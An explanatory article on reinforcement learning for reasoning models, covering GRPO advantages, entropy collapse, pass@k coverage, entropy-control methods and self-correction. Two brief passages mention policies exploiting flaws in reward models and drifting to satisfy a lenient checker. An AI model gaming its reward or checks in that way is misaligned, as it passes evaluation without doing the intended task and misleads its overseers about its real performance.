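# Exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning for reasoning models, and whether dense rewards suppress self-correction

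## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers usually build one in two broad stages. They first train a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. They then give it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and adjust it so that successful attempts become more likely. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own behaviour instead of from examples to copy. All reinforcement learning involves a tension between exploitation, which means repeating what already works, and exploration, which means trying alternatives that might work better.

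Much of the debate about training reasoning models is over what to reward. A single reward for the final answer is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it gives little information about a chain of several hundred steps. Rewarding individual steps gives more information, but it may also discourage the false starts and corrections that help a model solve hard problems.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model under training the policy. Given a problem and the text written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. One training step on one problem runs as follows:

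1. The policy produces a group of G complete solutions to the same problem. They differ because each token is a random draw from the policy's probabilities.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and returns a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is an outcome reward, because it depends on nothing except the final answer.
3. The training rule turns each reward into an advantage, a signed weight that is positive for solutions better than the group's average and negative for those below it.
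4. The optimizer changes the network's parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable in their context and tokens with a negative advantage less so.

The updated policy then generates the next group of solutions. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 8 problems with 8 solutions each in every step, and their standard runs on one small model made 584 updates.

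Training optimizes for whatever the checker accepts, which may not be exactly what its designers intended. When Singh and colleagues used a lenient checker that also accepted answers outside the required box, their models gradually stopped boxing answers. A strict checker removed the drift without lowering accuracy.

### Exploration and exploitation

The textbook example of exploration and exploitation is a slot machine with two levers, and *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, gives it actual payoffs. A player has pulled each lever five times. The left one paid $10 twice and nothing three times, an average of $4. The right one paid $10 once, an average of $2. With ten pulls remaining, the player can exploit the best current estimate by staying with the left lever or explore by trying the right one again. Exploring will probably cost a little money, but five pulls are too few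 for a reliable estimate. If the right lever actually pays $10 half the time, a player who abandons it won't learn this.

Pretraining gives a language model a large head start on exploration. The model already has a fair idea of what a solution looks like, so it does not have to search at random. Pretraining also limits what the model can learn, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model produces at least occasionally. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) showed this with a deliberately trivial task in which they rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, started with a probability of about 3.5% of producing the line and learned it after a plateau of about 40 steps. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned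 it.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes the standard formulation, in which the state is the problem plus the text so far, and an action is the choice of one token from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 entries. The chosen token is added to the text, so all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling. Developers can raise or lower this randomness with a setting called temperature, which flattens or sharpens the token probabilities. Training also tends to lower this randomness, sometimes so fast that researchers call it entropy collapse.

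The reward usually comes once, after the last token. Clay and colleagues point out that this makes the problem resemble the slot machine again, with each complete solution as one lever. At the level of tokens, however, the problem is a long series of choices in which an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Exploration can therefore mean sampling varied solutions to one problem, or trying and replacing approaches within a single solution, and a policy can do a lot of one but little of the other.

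### The advantage in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the most common rule for turning rewards into advantages. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense by taking the group's own average as the expectation. For a solution with reward R, the advantage is

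A = (R − mean R) / std R

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 solutions and scores from a trained reward model. With a checker that returns only 0 or 1, the formula becomes very simple, as Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, and Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, both show.

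Let p be the group success rate, the fraction of the group's solutions that are correct. The mean reward is then p. A share p of the solutions lies 1 − p above the mean and a share 1 − p lies p below it, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which equals p(1 − p). The standard deviation is the square root of that. Substituting R = 1 and R = 0 gives

correct solution: A = (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

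incorrect solution: A = −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

For a group of eight, the values are these:

| Correct solutions | p | Advantage of each correct solution | Advantage of each incorrect solution | Total weight on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none in group | 0 |

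(Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026) notes is slightly larger. For a group of eight it shrinks every advantage by between 6 and 7%.)

A lone success among seven failures gets seven times the weight of any one failure. When the policy solves a problem nearly every time, the rare failure gets the larger weight. The positive and negative weights in a group always sum to zero, and the total on each side is largest when the group is evenly split. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update for one problem equals √(p(1 − p)) times a direction, where p is the success rate and the direction is the average pull towards the correct solutions minus the average pull towards the incorrect ones. The multiplier is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for one or seven correct out of eight. Plain GRPO therefore ties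 the strength of training to the current success rate without an added schedule.

Some researchers reject dividing by the standard deviation, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out. The multiplier then becomes p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.11 for one correct answer in eight. The harder problem therefore gets 44% of the weight of an evenly split one, compared with 66% under GRPO. In a simulated training run by Bay and Yearick on 6,000 artificial problems, GRPO raised success on the hardest problems, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

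When all eight solutions are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no update. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) If a policy has probability q of solving a problem, a group of G solutions is uniform in this way with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G. For a group of eight, that is under 1% at q = 0.5 but 66% at q = 0.05. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection and found that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform. The share is higher on hard problems. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, assembled a set of Olympiad-level problems on which more than 80% of groups contained no correct solution at the start of training. One remedy, part of a method called DAPO, is to discard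 uniform groups and sample replacements.

Many versions of GRPO can still update the policy when the advantages are zero, because they also penalize it for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. Fatemi and colleagues trained a small model on four problems that it could not solve. The reward stayed at zero throughout, but the outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short outputs incur a smaller penalty.

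### The credit problem

GRPO with an outcome reward computes one advantage per solution and applies it to every token in that solution. The original version also divides by the solution's length, so each token counts for less in a longer solution, but tokens within a solution still have equal weight. If a solution is correct until an error in the last line, the correct steps receive the same negative advantage as the error (−2.65 in a group with seven successes and one failure). Likewise, if a solution begins with a mistaken substitution and later corrects it, the mistake receives the same positive advantage as the correction. Working out how much each step contributed to the result is called credit assignment.

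Failed solutions often contain many correct steps. In *InT*, Yang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first error in each of a set of failed solutions, and more than 60% of those errors came after the 50th step. By this assessment, all the steps before the first error were correct, but outcome-based training discouraged them along with the rest of the solution.

On average, training on outcomes still favours steps that raise the chance of success. Suppose that half the solutions to a problem contain a certain useful step, and that those solutions succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. Overall success is then 50%, so the advantages in a typical group are about +1 and −1. The useful step receives +1 in six cases out of ten and −1 in the other four, which averages to +0.2, so its probability rises. Bay and Yearick restate the standard result that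 subtracting a fixed baseline from the reward leaves the expected update pointing towards a higher success rate. Similarly, a mistaken step that lowers the chance of success becomes less likely in the long run, even though training rewards it whenever the solution recovers.

An average of +0.2 is hard to detect in a single batch of individual values of +1 and −1. In a chain of several hundred steps, most steps change the chance of success by far less than in this example. The credit problem with outcome rewards is therefore mainly noise and the number of samples needed to average it out.

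The proposed remedy is a process reward, which rewards each part of a solution according to how good that part is judged to be. Papers also call it a dense reward, in contrast to the sparse reward at the end. The scores often come from a process reward model, a separate model trained to rate steps. Its training labels may come from people who mark each step, or from an automatic procedure that restarts the policy from a partial solution many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. *DeepSeekMath* already included a version of GRPO in which such a model scored every step, and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalized scores from that point to the end. Yang and colleagues, in *InT*, name two obstacles. Reliable step scores are hard to obtain, and lowering the probability of a bad step does not by itself supply a better one. Dense rewards also differ in what they reward.

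### pass@1 and pass@k

Experiments on exploration often use two measures of accuracy. Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled solution is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If each sample solves a given problem with probability q and the samples are independent, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − q)^k. The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

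Pass@1 and pass@8 can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a test has two problems. Policy A solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second, while policy B solves each 30% of the time. A's pass@1 is 45% and B's is 30%. With eight attempts, A is almost certain to solve the first problem but still cannot solve the second, so its pass@8 is 50%. B's pass@8 is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. Because B can solve both problems, it could learn more from further training.

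Researchers estimate pass@1 and pass@k from samples. Singh and colleagues measured pass@1 by sampling 8 solutions to each of 200 test problems and averaging the share that were correct. Estimates of pass@k for hard problems need more caution, because a success rate well below 1 in k will often be measured as zero. Yang and colleagues, in *InT*, worked with 334 competition problems whose measured pass@128 was zero. When they sampled again using only the problem statements, 40 of the problems yielded at least one correct solution.

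## Exploration across solutions: entropy and coverage

Researchers usually track a policy's entropy, a measure of how random its token choices are, to see whether training is narrowing the range of solutions the policy can reach. Entropy takes little compute to measure at every training step, and it falls quickly in ordinary runs. It is only a rough guide to exploration, because a policy can become less random and still have every way of solving a problem that it had before, or lose correct solutions while staying fairly random.

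### Token entropy and why it collapses

If p is the policy's probability for a possible next token, the entropy at a given position in a solution is

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and the unit is the nat. If four next tokens are equally likely, at 0.25 each, H is ln 4, or 1.39. If training raises one of them to 0.97 and leaves the others at 0.01, H drops to 0.17. The quantity e^H is roughly the number of live options: 4 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Training programs usually log the average of H over all positions in a batch of solutions. Positions differ a lot, though. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports higher entropy at words such as "because" and "however", which connect steps, and where a model checks or corrects itself.

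In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters without intervening to maintain entropy. In every run, entropy dropped steeply at the start and then kept declining towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that deeper entropy collapse is associated with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right.

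The cause lies in which tokens an update strengthens. Take a position with two options, at 0.8 and 0.2, where H is 0.50. If an update moves 0.05 of probability to the likely token, H falls to 0.42. If it moves 0.05 to the unlikely token, H rises to 0.56. For a plain policy-gradient update with learning rate η, Cui and colleagues show that the change in entropy at a position is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(ln π, π · A)

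where π is a token's current probability, A is its advantage, and the covariance runs over the tokens that the policy might choose. Entropy therefore falls when the tokens that are already likely also tend to have high advantages. Outcome rewards usually produce this situation:

1. A pretrained model's more probable solutions are also more often correct, so likely tokens tend to receive positive advantages.
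2. The update raises the probability of those tokens and lowers that of the alternatives.
3. The next group contains more solutions of the favoured kind and fewer that could earn a reward for an alternative.
4. The next update therefore strengthens the favoured kind again.

The incorrect solutions don't cancel this effect, even though the advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*. Strengthening a solution lowers entropy and weakening it raises entropy, if the solution is already probable enough, and the effect grows with its probability. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, its correct solutions were consistently more probable than its incorrect ones, so the correct solutions had the larger effect on entropy.

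A rare approach can disappear even if it works well. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, analyse a policy that chooses among several ways to begin a solution. If it chooses an opening with probability q and then succeeds with probability μ, the pressure on that opening's probability is q(μ − μ̄), where μ̄ is the policy's average success rate. An opening that works half the time loses probability if the average is 59%. An opening that beats the average gains probability, but slowly if it is rare. With μ at 0.7, a group of eight sampled solutions has a 44% chance of including a success through that opening when q is 0.1, but only about a 5% chance when q is 0.01.

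A few tokens account for most of the fall in entropy. At the first step of one run by Cui and colleagues, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Covariance was also higher on easy problems than on hard ones, so the problems a policy already solves reduce its entropy the most.

### The link between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that one simple curve described the relation between entropy and validation accuracy R in their runs:

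R = −a · e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy, e^H is 1, so the predicted accuracy is b − a, which the researchers interpret as a ceiling. If, for illustration, a were 0.1 and b were 0.6, the predicted accuracy would be 40% at H = 0.7, 46% at H = 0.35 and 50% at H = 0.

When fitted to only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, the curve predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. For Qwen2.5-7B, three training methods followed the same curve. One of them, PRIME, uses a process reward model, so in this comparison a denser reward did not produce more accuracy for a given loss of entropy.

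The curve is weaker evidence about cause, because it describes runs in which nobody intervened on entropy. In those runs, entropy falls steadily while accuracy rises steadily, and two quantities that each move in one direction will often fit a smooth curve whether or not one drives the other. When Cui and colleagues did control entropy, they found no relation between the level they imposed and accuracy. They also mention that other researchers saw different patterns with different starting models, or with training data that did not come from the policy itself.

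### Coverage and the pass@k dispute

Coverage is the range of correct solutions that a policy can still reach with a realistic number of samples. Across a set of problems, researchers measure it as pass@k for a large k. For a single problem, they can measure what share of the distinct correct solutions appears among the samples.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a long dispute by comparing trained models with their base models. The trained models were better at k = 1, often by a wide margin, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Training had made the model more reliable on problems it already solved sometimes, but the trained model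 no longer solved some problems that the base model solved rarely.

A high pass@k could come from lucky guesses, since a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of its 25. Guessing therefore explains little of the result on that set. The researchers also found that the trained models' solutions were already fairly probable under the base models, and concluded that training had selected among existing abilities without adding new ones. This fits the film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues, in which a model could learn a line only if it already produced that line occasionally.

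Cui and colleagues accept that there is a ceiling but attribute it to entropy collapse, so in their view better training could raise it. Later comparisons support the view that the result depends on how the model is trained. Zhou and Li tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Averaged over six benchmarks, pass@1 rose from 38% to 51%, but pass@64 rose only from 75.4% to 76.0%. In OLMo-3, another open series, developers first fine-tuned the model on worked examples and on comparisons between better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 from 51% to 61% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%.

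These numbers show that a higher pass@1 need not mean a lower pass@64, but they do not refute Yue and colleagues. Base models often overtake the trained models only at values of k above 64, and the OLMo comparison starts from a fine-tuned model, which may already have lost some of the base model's range. A narrower conclusion therefore seems right, that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model with a plain outcome reward tends to concentrate probability on solutions the model can already produce.

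### What happens to abandoned solutions

On most mathematics problems nobody knows how many correct solutions exist, so it is hard to tell how many a model has lost. Zhou and Li therefore used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. A program can list every correct expression. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7, among other ways. Zhou and Li grouped the expressions by their first number and operator, so these two are in the same group because both start with "4 ×".

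They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and sampled 320 solutions to each of 150 held-out problems at several points in the run:

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of correct solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Coverage first rose and then fell. Formatting explains the early rise at least partly, since fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in a valid format. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose more than fivefold while coverage fell by two thirds. Both fell over the last 125 steps. Coverage also fell on problems that the model could still solve, dropping from 56% to 29% on the 58 problems that it solved at both step 50 and step 275. Another 33 problems that it had solved at step 50 went unsolved at step 275, even with 2,048 samples each.

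Zhou and Li then gave the trained model the opening of a solution it rarely produced, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let it continue. At step 275, the model completed a solution from the chosen group 1.8% of the time without the opening and 21.2% of the time with it. With the same help at step 50, it did so only 11.3% of the time. Training had therefore made the model better at finishing these solutions but much less likely to start them. They also tested 28 openings that had appeared at step 50 but never appeared in 320 samples per problem at step 275. Given one of these, the step-275 model still completed a matching solution 53% of the time.

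In a separate series of models trained with GRPO, the share of correct solutions found fell from 47% to 27%, and supplying an opening raised completion from 10% to 19%. This recovery was smaller than in the PPO run, but in the same direction.

This pattern is easy to find in Countdown because only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation remain after the opening. Zhou and Li also tested longer problems, giving the trained model first calculations that its base model had used but that it had dropped. It still reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500, a set of harder competition problems. In one GSM8K problem, a baker ends up with 110 cookies and the task is to work out last year's number. The base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. The trained model never did so in 64 attempts and usually set up an equation instead. Both models solved the problem reliably,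 so the change would not show up in their accuracy on it.

If much of the loss happens at the beginning, adding randomness everywhere is a poor remedy. When Zhou and Li raised the sampling temperature at step 275, coverage rose only from 11.1% to 12.7% and pass@1 fell slightly. Blending some of the network's later layers with their step-50 values worked better, raising coverage to 15.2% without lowering pass@1. In *Where Rollouts Begin*, Kim and No propose adding variety at the first token of the reasoning. The policy's distribution over that token is sharply peaked, but the choice has little to do with whether the solution is correct, so varying it should reduce accuracy only slightly.

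### Does more entropy mean more exploration?

A single entropy figure combines several kinds of randomness, as Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, show with an exact formula. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, the entropy of its complete solutions is

H = h(p) + p · H(correct) + (1 − p) · H(incorrect)

where h(p) is the uncertainty about whether a solution will succeed, and the other terms are the entropies among correct and among incorrect solutions. Suppose that correct solutions have an entropy of 2 nats and incorrect ones 6 nats, and that training raises p from 0.25 to 0.75. Total entropy then falls from 5.6 to 3.6 nats, although the variety among correct solutions has not changed at all. The policy has simply stopped making so many different mistakes.

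Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen models with six methods each and found that entropy did not predict which method would be most accurate. A method called GTPO drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. Its final MATH500 accuracy was still 61.0% on the smaller model and 71.0% on the larger, compared with 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO. In all 12 trained models, incorrect solutions had higher average token entropy than correct ones. When the researchers compared solutions to the same problem, the difference remained clear in 10 of the 12.

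They also sorted correct solutions by mathematical strategy and measured how much of the original variety each method preserved. Methods that kept more strategies generally had higher pass@64. GTPO kept the fewest and had the lowest pass@64 of the six methods (85.6% on the smaller model, against 93.0% for GRPO). Near-zero entropy therefore hurt coverage much more than single-attempt accuracy. The comparison involves only five or six methods per model, with one training run each, so the link between strategies and pass@64 is tentative.

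Spurious rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is right, provide another test. Earlier studies had found that some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when each reward was decided by a coin flip. One explanation was that the test problems had appeared in the models' pretraining data. Another was that clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability, might favour solutions the model was already likely to produce.

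Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards with and without clipping. Entropy fell and accuracy on MATH500 sometimes declined with clipping, while entropy rose and accuracy often improved without it. Clipping therefore cannot have produced the gains. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens in these runs, and the researchers calculate that the ordinary reward term contributed at least 17 times as much to the update as clipping did.

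Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy has no fixed causal relation to accuracy, even though the evidence above favors higher entropy. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Llama 8B improved about as much with clipping, which lowers entropy, as without it. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then fell sharply because the updates became too large. When they trained the Qwen model on harder problems with clipping, its accuracy fluctuated without improving. Lower entropy can help when a model's most probable solutions are mostly right, but can entrench its errors when they are mostly wrong.

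It is less clear why random rewards should help at all. Chen and colleagues compare them with a true checker and calculate how much advantage the correct solutions lose. With c correct solutions in a group of G, the expected loss is c(G − c)/G. For a group of 16, that is 4 when 8 solutions are correct and 3 when 12 are, so random rewards disrupt a strong model less. But the expected loss equals the total advantage that a true checker would have given the correct solutions, so on average coin flips carry no information about correctness. The calculation helps to explain why strong models train more smoothly on random rewards, but not where a gain in accuracy would come from.

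### Keeping entropy up during training

The most direct remedy is an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the policy for being random. Its coefficient is hard to set. Cui and colleagues found that 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect and that 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. Holding the policy close to its starting model also kept entropy steady but lowered accuracy, so steady entropy is evidently not enough to improve accuracy.

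An adaptive coefficient avoids the difficulty of choosing one value for a whole run. It rises when entropy is below a target and falls when entropy is above it. A method called EntroPIC uses the same kind of feedback but adjusts the weights of correct and incorrect solutions instead of adding a bonus. When entropy is too low, it gives incorrect solutions more weight, because pushing probability away from them tends to spread it out. In tests by Li and colleagues on three mathematics benchmarks, EntroPIC preserved slightly more coverage than GRPO but did not improve single-attempt accuracy. It averaged 75.3% on pass@32, compared with 74.0% for GRPO, and 46.6% on single attempts, compared with 47.2%.

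*Reasoning with Exploration* instead adds a separate bonus to each token's advantage. The bonus grows with the policy's entropy, or uncertainty, at that position. A cap keeps it from reversing the direction of the original update. The optimizer treats the bonus as a constant, so the update does not directly reward the policy for becoming more random.

DAPO, which also discards uniform groups, raises the upper clipping limit. PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of solutions, and clipping keeps these updates from moving the policy too far. If a token has a positive advantage, the updates stop raising its probability once it has grown by a set proportion, usually 20%. A token at 1% therefore stops at 1.2%, while a token at 90% would have to reach 108%, so clipping never restrains it. In practice, the upper limit mostly restricts rare tokens. DAPO raises it to 28%, which lets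 the probability of rare tokens in correct solutions increase further.

Cui and colleagues compared this change with two methods of their own. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes large changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. Both affect only a tiny share of tokens, between about one in 5,000 and one in 500. The averages over seven mathematics benchmarks were:

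| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Higher clipping limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

All three methods helped the larger model more. Cui and colleagues suggest this is because the larger model has more useful solutions to discover through exploration, but two model sizes are weak evidence for that.

They also report that the higher clipping limit helped early in training and then became unstable. In longer runs on Qwen3-4B-Base by Li and colleagues, however, accuracy with the higher limit was still improving after 400,000 training samples, while Clip-Cov lost accuracy on MATH-500 after 300,000 because entropy rose too far. In one of the runs by Yu and colleagues, accuracy on MATH-500 with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as the outputs grew to the length limit. Protecting a few rare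 tokens can help, but a rule that works early in a run may not be safe later.

Entrocraft, which Li and colleagues propose, lets developers choose an entropy curve in advance. At each step it compares the current entropy with a target range. If entropy is too low, it leaves solutions with positive advantages out of the update, so only the incorrect ones have an effect and entropy rises. If entropy is too high, it leaves out solutions with negative advantages. Within the range it uses all of them. Average accuracy on the three benchmarks rose from 47.2% with GRPO to 53.5% with Entrocraft, and pass@32 rose from 74.0% to 78.2%. On the 2025 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, pass@32 rose from 40.0% to 46.7%, or two more problems. This gain is given as 50% in the paper's introduction, but the results table does not support that figure. When the researchers added Entrocraft to GSPO, a relative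 of GRPO, average accuracy rose by only 2.4 points.

Entrocraft can follow different entropy curves, so Li and colleagues also tested when exploration is most useful. A constant entropy target of 0.5 worked at first but became unstable after about 200,000 training samples. A target that fell steadily from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 kept the run stable and gave the best results. After 400,000 samples, accuracy on the 2025 AIME was 16.2%, compared with 13.6% for the higher clipping limit and 9.4% for plain GRPO, which had not improved since the first 100,000.

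They attribute the constant target's failure to the policy's rising success rate. Entrocraft raises entropy by training only on incorrect solutions, and a policy that solves most of its problems produces few of them. Late in training, each attempt to restore entropy therefore uses only a few samples and can easily overshoot. The experiment favours high entropy early and lower entropy later, but part of the falling target's advantage may come from this weakness in the method, since a falling target requires fewer corrections when they become unreliable.

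## Exploration within a solution: wrong turns, reflection and self-correction

Entropy and coverage describe the range of solutions a policy might produce, but not what happens within a single chain of reasoning, where a model can try an approach, find that it fails and replace it. Researchers often group several such behaviours as "reflection", but only some can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

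### Wrong turns, backtracking and self-correction

A wrong turn is a mistaken step or run of steps, whether or not the model repairs it later. Backtracking means abandoning one line of reasoning for another, and self-correction means replacing an earlier mistake with something correct. A confirming check tests a result and leaves it unchanged. Empty reflection uses the language of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", but repeats the earlier result without new work. Reflection is the general term for going back over earlier reasoning, so it can include all of these except the wrong turn.

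An invented solution contains all five. The problem is to count the positive integers below 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5.

| Step | Text of the solution | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List them: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 and so on. | First approach |
| 2 | This will take too long. Count the multiples of 3 and of 5 instead. | Backtracking |
| 3 | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 of 5, so the answer is 52. | Wrong turn |
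| 4 | That counts the six multiples of 15 twice. The answer is 52 − 6 = 46. | Self-correction |
| 5 | Every 15 consecutive integers include 7 such numbers, which makes 42 up to 90. Adding 93, 95, 96 and 99 gives 46. | Confirming check |
| 6 | Wait, let me think again. The answer is 46. | Empty reflection |

Step 2 abandons a method that would have worked, so backtracking doesn't have to follow a mistake. Step 4 repairs a mistake without changing the method or using any typical word of doubt. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) defines backtracking more narrowly in its instructions for a model that classifies reasoning steps, limiting the term to abandoning a line of reasoning that has failed. Under these instructions, a check counts as verification even if it exposes an error, and a step that only restates a result counts as "other".

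Searching for particular words is not a reliable way to make these distinctions. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a solution that their word search flagged as self-reflection because it contained the phrase "check again", although the model was trying values of k one at a time and was only moving on to the next. They left "wait" out of their search list because it produced too many false matches.

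### Why variety across solutions is a separate matter

Suppose a problem has two plausible approaches, one that always fails and one that always works. A nearly deterministic policy tries the bad approach first every time, then switches to the good one when the first fails. Its entropy is close to zero and the eight solutions in a group are nearly identical, yet each includes a wrong turn and a recovery. GRPO won't remove the wrong start, because all eight solutions are correct and so have zero advantage.

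A varied policy might instead pick either approach with equal probability and carry it through without revising. The entropy of that choice is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The policy's pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%, compared with 100% on both for the nearly deterministic policy. Measured by entropy, the varied policy explores more, although it never changes course within a solution. Neither entropy collapse nor high entropy is therefore enough to show whether a model still corrects itself.

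### How reflection grows under outcome rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known report of reflection growing during training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It rewarded only correct final answers and the required output format, not the reasoning steps. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models, including process reward models, for reasoning tasks because policies tend to exploit their flaws in large training runs. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

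DeepSeek also tracked ten words it took as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". Their count rose five- to sevenfold over the run. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

An outcome reward can produce this growth without rewarding reflection directly. If solutions that include a repair succeed more often, repairs become more common on average, as any other useful step would, and GRPO reinforces the word "wait" along with them. The extra tokens don't reduce the reward as long as the solution stays within the length limit.

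The record is imperfect evidence of new reasoning skills. DeepSeek doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at about step 8,200 and reports that accuracy and length jumped at that point. The spike in "wait" came at around the same time, so the higher limit may explain part of it. The list also includes "but" and "however", which often have nothing to do with reflection.

Longer text could also account for much of the rise in the number of reflective words. When Liu and colleagues gave 500 competition problems to both models, correct answers averaged 621 characters from DeepSeek-V3-Base and 4,965 from R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. If DeepSeek counted total occurrences, a five- to sevenfold rise may mean that these words became no more frequent relative to the length of the text. The comparison is rough because the two measurements may use different problems.

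Liu and colleagues also argue that GRPO's division by length can itself make solutions longer, because it penalises each token less in a longer incorrect solution. An incorrect solution with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.001 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.000125 if it has 8,000. Their method, Dr. GRPO, removes this division too, and in their runs it stopped incorrect solutions from growing steadily longer.

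### Reflection in base models

Base models can show reflection before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "Let's check if we made an error" in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, and signs of self-reflection in nearly all the base models they tested. They counted only cases that both a word search and a second language model identified as self-reflection. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so training appears to have amplified an existing behaviour.

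*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by Essential AI, tested repair more directly. Researchers inserted errors into correct chains of reasoning, added the word "Wait," and let partly trained OLMo-2 models continue. They tested 240 combinations of 40 checkpoints (saved stages of training) and six datasets. In 231 of these, the model explicitly recognized and addressed an inserted error at least once. When the model continued from its own failed attempt instead, it corrected an error at least once in 154 of 240. One success per combination is a low bar. The results show that base models can repair errors when "Wait," prompts them to reconsider, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

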